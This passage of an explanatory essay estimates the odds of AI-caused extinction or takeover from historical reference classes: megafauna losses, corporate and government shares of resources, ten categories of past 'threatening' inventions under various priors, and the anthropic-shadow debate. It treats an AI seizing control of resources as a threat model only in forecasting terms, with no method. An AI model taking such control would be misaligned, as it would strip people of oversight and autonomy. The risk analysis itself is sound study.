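Every row uses the same megafauna data, yet the answer in the second column changes by a factor of 450, so the reference class problem also arises within a single class. The top row fits the view that only human-like general intelligence matters, and the middle row fits the view that chimpanzees were also a leap in intelligence over what came before. Freitas-Groff takes the rarity of such extinctions as a sign that humans may be a special case, but he adds that humans are also the most intelligent species, and intelligence is the feature people fear in AI.

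Other choices within the reference class matter less. One is how quickly a superhuman AI would do what took people thousands of years. He gave equal weight to two assumptions: that AI needs about as much time as a species does, and that its speed depends on how much computation it performs. Under the second assumption, the full effect occurs within fifty years. Weighting the two equally halves the eventual figure for control of resources, from 12 to 6 percent.

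He also looked at the animals' history for clues about whether speed matters. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 percent of megafauna disappeared. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, 11 to 26 percent did. At the midpoints of these ranges, the loss was about four times as high where people arrived suddenly. This fits the worry that a fast jump in AI's abilities would be more dangerous than a gradual one, although people can prepare for AI and the animals could not prepare for hunters.

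A reader suggested that a closer comparison would be the other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* and competed with it for food and land. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that about one of 18 such species, the Neanderthals, might have died out because of us. That rate, 5.6 percent, would be close to the average for the species class, but he found the evidence too unclear to include.

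### Why control looks likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff was surprised that his estimates for takeover were so much higher than those for extinction. They were higher mostly because history contains many examples of takeover and none of human extinction. Companies own between 54 and 63 percent of the world's assets, by two calculations he cites, and governments spend 44 percent of American GDP. Several inventions have also transformed the world.

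But the takeover figures describe something much milder than the word suggests. A figure of 20 percent means a 20 percent share of resources, not a 20 percent chance of losing everything. The figure for AI systems so far comes from forecasts of how much work machines could do, and those machines would still belong to somebody. Freitas-Groff has said that his estimate measures how much of the future would depend on AI, and that people could keep their autonomy if they decide what the AI does.

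That row also seems to contain a mistake. The fifty-year estimates he lists for AI's share of the economy range from 52 to 69 percent, but he reports their average as 31 percent. If he used that average to calculate the overall figure of 16 percent, the overall figure is too low.

### How the averages differ by a factor of a hundred

The two averages for extinction, 0.03 and 4 percent, come from the same classes with the same weights. The 4 percent figure is an ordinary average. The 0.03 percent figure is a geometric average of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so a single tiny value greatly lowers the result. For example, two classes at 10 percent and 0.01 percent have an ordinary average of about 5 percent and a geometric average of 0.33 percent. A zero would make the geometric average zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next lowest value.

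The right average depends on what the weights mean. If they are the chances that each class is the correct one, the ordinary average is right, because the result can't fall below any one class's probability times its weight. The geometric average makes more sense for combining several noisy estimates of the same quantity. The classes look more like rival theories than noisy measurements, so the ordinary average's 4 percent is easier to defend. That figure relies heavily on the species class. If that class had half the weight, it would supply 3.3 of the 3.75 points before rounding.

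Comparing forecasters' track records wouldn't settle the matter either. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the other to have a 95 percent chance of a higher score. It is therefore nearly impossible to tell from a track record whether a forecaster rates one-in-a-million risks as one-in-a-hundred.

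### Ten dangerous-looking inventions and no extinction

The class of past inventions comes closest to the optimists' argument, because people could have feared these technologies and none of them wiped us out. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that, in a definition quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn a great many balls and no black one, and the question is what we can infer from that about the next draw.

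Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. He put inventions that replaced one another in the same category and, judging by his figures, ended up with ten categories.

To turn ten harmless cases into a probability, we need a prior. A convenient kind works like a set of imaginary cases, *a* of them ending in extinction and *b* of them not. After *n* real cases without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is

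a / (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule, which Davidson started from, sets *a* and *b* to 1. Freitas-Groff used the *Jeffreys prior*, a common choice for people who want to assume very little, which sets both to one half. The formula then becomes

1 / (2 + 2n)

With ten categories it gives 1/22, or 4.5 percent. Other priors give different answers:

| Prior | Risk before counting | After 10 harmless cases | After 91 harmless cases |
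|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Sceptical (a = 0.5, b = 49.5) | 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

After ten cases, the highest estimate is ten times the lowest, and the gap comes entirely from the prior. An estimate that began at 1 percent has barely changed. The estimates from the first two priors fall a long way, but only because those priors start by giving a threatening invention an even chance of killing everybody, which few people believe. Freitas-Groff concedes that the estimates depend heavily on the prior, and suggests treating them as something like an upper limit because they leave out everything else we know, including that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years.

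We can also compare how well different levels of risk fit the record, without using priors. If every threatening invention carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of ten caused it. At a 5 percent risk the chance would be 60 percent, and at a 50 percent risk only about one in a thousand. The record is therefore more than 900 times as likely if the risk is 1 percent than if it is 50 percent, but only about 1.5 times as likely if the risk is 1 percent than if it is 5 percent.

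Freitas-Groff calculates a limit in the same spirit. He looks for the level of risk at which a clean record of *n* cases would have only a 1 percent chance of occurring, which is

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For ten cases the answer is 37 percent. We can read this as the highest risk that the record doesn't rule out, and it is far higher than most people who worry about AI think the risk is. To rule out a 1 percent risk by the same standard, we would need about 460 threatening inventions in a row without an extinction.

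Ten harmless inventions are strong evidence against the claim that technologies of this kind nearly always end in disaster, but weak evidence against a 5 percent estimate of the risk from AI. On Laplace's rule, they leave an 8.3 percent chance that the next invention will be fatal, and a 48 percent chance that at least one of the next ten will be. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar model to conclude that if the future holds much more technological change than the past, the lack of harm so far gives limited confidence about what is coming.

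### Which inventions count as threatening

The number ten is a judgement. When Freitas-Groff counted single inventions instead of categories, the estimate fell from 4.5 to 0.5 percent. His figures imply that this longer list had about 91 inventions. For a third method, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with a plausible claim of extinction risk and applied that share to the past. This gave the equivalent of seven or eight threatening inventions and an estimate of 5.9 percent.

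Counting 91 inventions separately makes sense only if each was an independent test. If several were versions of the same weapon, surviving the fifth adds little evidence to surviving the first. Grouping them into ten broad categories, however, may hide real differences. Someone who wants a low figure could count every invention ever made. A thousand harmless cases would bring the Jeffreys estimate down to 0.05 percent, but nobody thought most of those inventions, such as the zip fastener, could end the world.

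Freitas-Groff admits that the list is subjective, and he compiled it knowing how each case turned out. Hindsight can make the count too low, because people at the time might have feared inventions that now look tame and so are not on the list. It can also make the count too high, because they might have seen no danger in inventions that we now know to be powerful. Warnings made at the time would be a better basis for the list, but many of them concerned smaller harms, as the history of false alarms shows.

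*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses a lower threshold and finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, or about one every fifty years. It argues that the mere presence of new technology can't raise the risk far above that rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused such a catastrophe. Whether none has depends on how we assign causes. The essay notes that most of the worst events had several causes, and a war fought with tanks and bombers is partly a technological catastrophe. Its more useful suggestion is to start from the historical rate and then ask what is new about the technology in question.

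A more recent example of reasoning from zero concerns AI itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described what people now call recursive self-improvement. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that sixty years later there had been "exactly zero instances" of it. This observation bears on feasibility, but it is weak evidence even there, because for most of those sixty years no machine could do any AI research.

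### The anthropic shadow

All of these calculations treat our survival as ordinary evidence, like a run of coin tosses. Some philosophers and scientists object that it isn't, because nobody would be left to record our extinction. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this argument to failed predictions of doom.

The argument first came up in physics, when some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might set off a process that would destroy the planet. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), by the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom, points out that the Earth's survival through billions of years of natural particle collisions is not good evidence of safety, because however often such disasters happen, any observer will be living on a planet that has so far escaped. The paper instead uses the date of the Earth's formation, which avoids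 this problem. If disasters were frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours did, because late ones would seldom have had time to develop.

The astronomer Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, put the idea into a small model. Call the chance of a great catastrophe in some period P, and the chance that humans survive one Q. Among people who are still alive afterwards, the chance that their own past contains a catastrophe is

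PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance (P) of striking a planet, and life has a 10 percent chance (Q) of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 are struck, and life continues on 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that were spared, that leaves 550 with somebody to study the past. Only 50 of them, or 9 percent, have a catastrophe in their history, so the survivors' records understate the true risk by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and a catastrophe that nobody can survive never appears in anybody's history.

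In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed this into a general warning about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They concluded that we systematically underestimate the frequency of any catastrophe that leaves no observers. For events certain to extinguish humanity, they thought historical estimates deserved no confidence. They used the term *anthropic shadow* for the part of possible history that nobody could have lived to see.

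### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even though we could not easily have had different evidence.

Thomas asks us to imagine Jack, who lives on an Earth where each generation faces some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and where a known share of eruptions would end all life. Jack looks at the rocks, counts the eruptions so far, and finds that none was fatal. Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars, where nobody risks extinction. Her existence doesn't depend on what happened on Earth, so she could have found a dead planet. She will naturally take the long survival of life on Earth as a sign that eruptions are fairly rare. But Jack knows everything about the Earth that Jill knows. The only difference is that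 he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas doesn't see how that could give either of them evidence about volcanoes.

A second example is about the survivors' records. A man tosses a coin many times to learn how often it lands heads, and his dog barks at some of the heads. This time the dog never barks. The man has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence, though it would have been evidence of few heads if he hadn't been watching. Heads stand for eruptions and barks for fatal ones. Thomas concludes that once Jack has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence of how often they happen. *Against Anthropic Shadow* earlier made much the same argument about people who toss coins under a sky that is more likely to be blue when heads are rare.

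The number 5.5 comes from looking at half of the evidence. We can see this by comparing two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, when Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods and Q is 10 percent:

1. Life is much likelier to last 11 periods if eruptions are rare. Survival alone favours the 1-in-11 hypothesis by about 281 to 1.
2. Among worlds where life did last, a record with one eruption in it is commoner if eruptions are frequent. This favours the 1-in-2 hypothesis by about 3.9 to 1.
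3. Putting the two together, the evidence favours the 1-in-11 hypothesis by about 72 to 1, exactly as it would if Jack had tossed a coin 11 times and seen one head.

Thomas compares the mistake of using only the second step to a doctor reading a test result and forgetting how common the disease is. The observed frequency is a fair guide after all.

The main disagreement is over whether the first step is legitimate. Thomas gives an example in which it would not be. A researcher who seeks out a group of hundred-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack, since he would have found living centenarians anyway. A researcher who signs up young people at random and later finds all of them alive at a hundred learns a great deal. Defenders of the shadow think we are like the first group, and Thomas thinks our position is closer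 to the second.

He admits that the answer depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. If the universe contains a vast number of planets, somebody will be alive somewhere no matter how frequent the eruptions are. Someone who assumes they would be among the living will skip the first step and keep only the 3.9 to 1 ratio. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances should not require a theory of how many people a coin toss will bring into existence.

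A commenter criticized the toy model with an example meant to warn about selection effects, but the example makes it more attractive to count survival as evidence. Suppose the risk of human extinction had been 10 percent a year for the past 250 years. Our chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 275 billion. Someone who refuses to count survival as evidence has to say that these 250 years give no reason to doubt the 10 percent figure, which is very hard to believe.

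The dispute is still open. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which takes the anthropic shadow seriously, estimates that it would shorten the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases. It adds that a catastrophe might be long overdue and that a small human action could then trigger it, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon.

### What the shadow would change

For inventions, the shadow can cancel the comfort that optimists take from the record, but it gives nobody a reason to be more afraid than they were before they looked at it. If its defenders are right, the ten harmless categories carry no information about an invention that would leave no survivors, so everybody goes back to their prior. A person who started at 50 percent stays there instead of dropping to 4.5 percent, and one who started at 1 percent stays there instead of dropping to 0.8 percent.

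It also matters less for disasters that leave survivors to record them. Bostrom's black balls include any technology that by default kills 15 percent of the world's people or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. Most people would survive such a disaster. No invention has caused one so far, and the Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of the people then alive. The absence of such disasters counts as full evidence whichever side is right, but only about catastrophes of that size.

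The shadow matters least where the record is long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is

e^(−μt)

From this they concluded that the yearly risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones, is very probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

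They then tested whether the shadow could spoil the result, since perhaps only a species with a long past can develop science and date its own fossils. They found that even then, if natural extinction were very common, most of the few lineages that developed science would have done so quickly and would have short histories, unlike ours. In their main model of how science might arise, correcting for the shadow never changed the bounds by more than a factor of two. The record would lose its value as evidence only if science required a fixed and very long time to develop, which they thought implausible. Thomas argues that even the small correction is unnecessary.

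None of this carries over to new technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that they can offer no such guarantee for risks our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war. Applying their formula to the 81 years since the first atomic bomb shows why. The same standard that gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for extinction from natural causes gives a much weaker limit of about 2.8 percent a year, or 1 in 35, for nuclear extinction. The formula sets no limit for superhuman AI, because nobody has lived alongside it yet.
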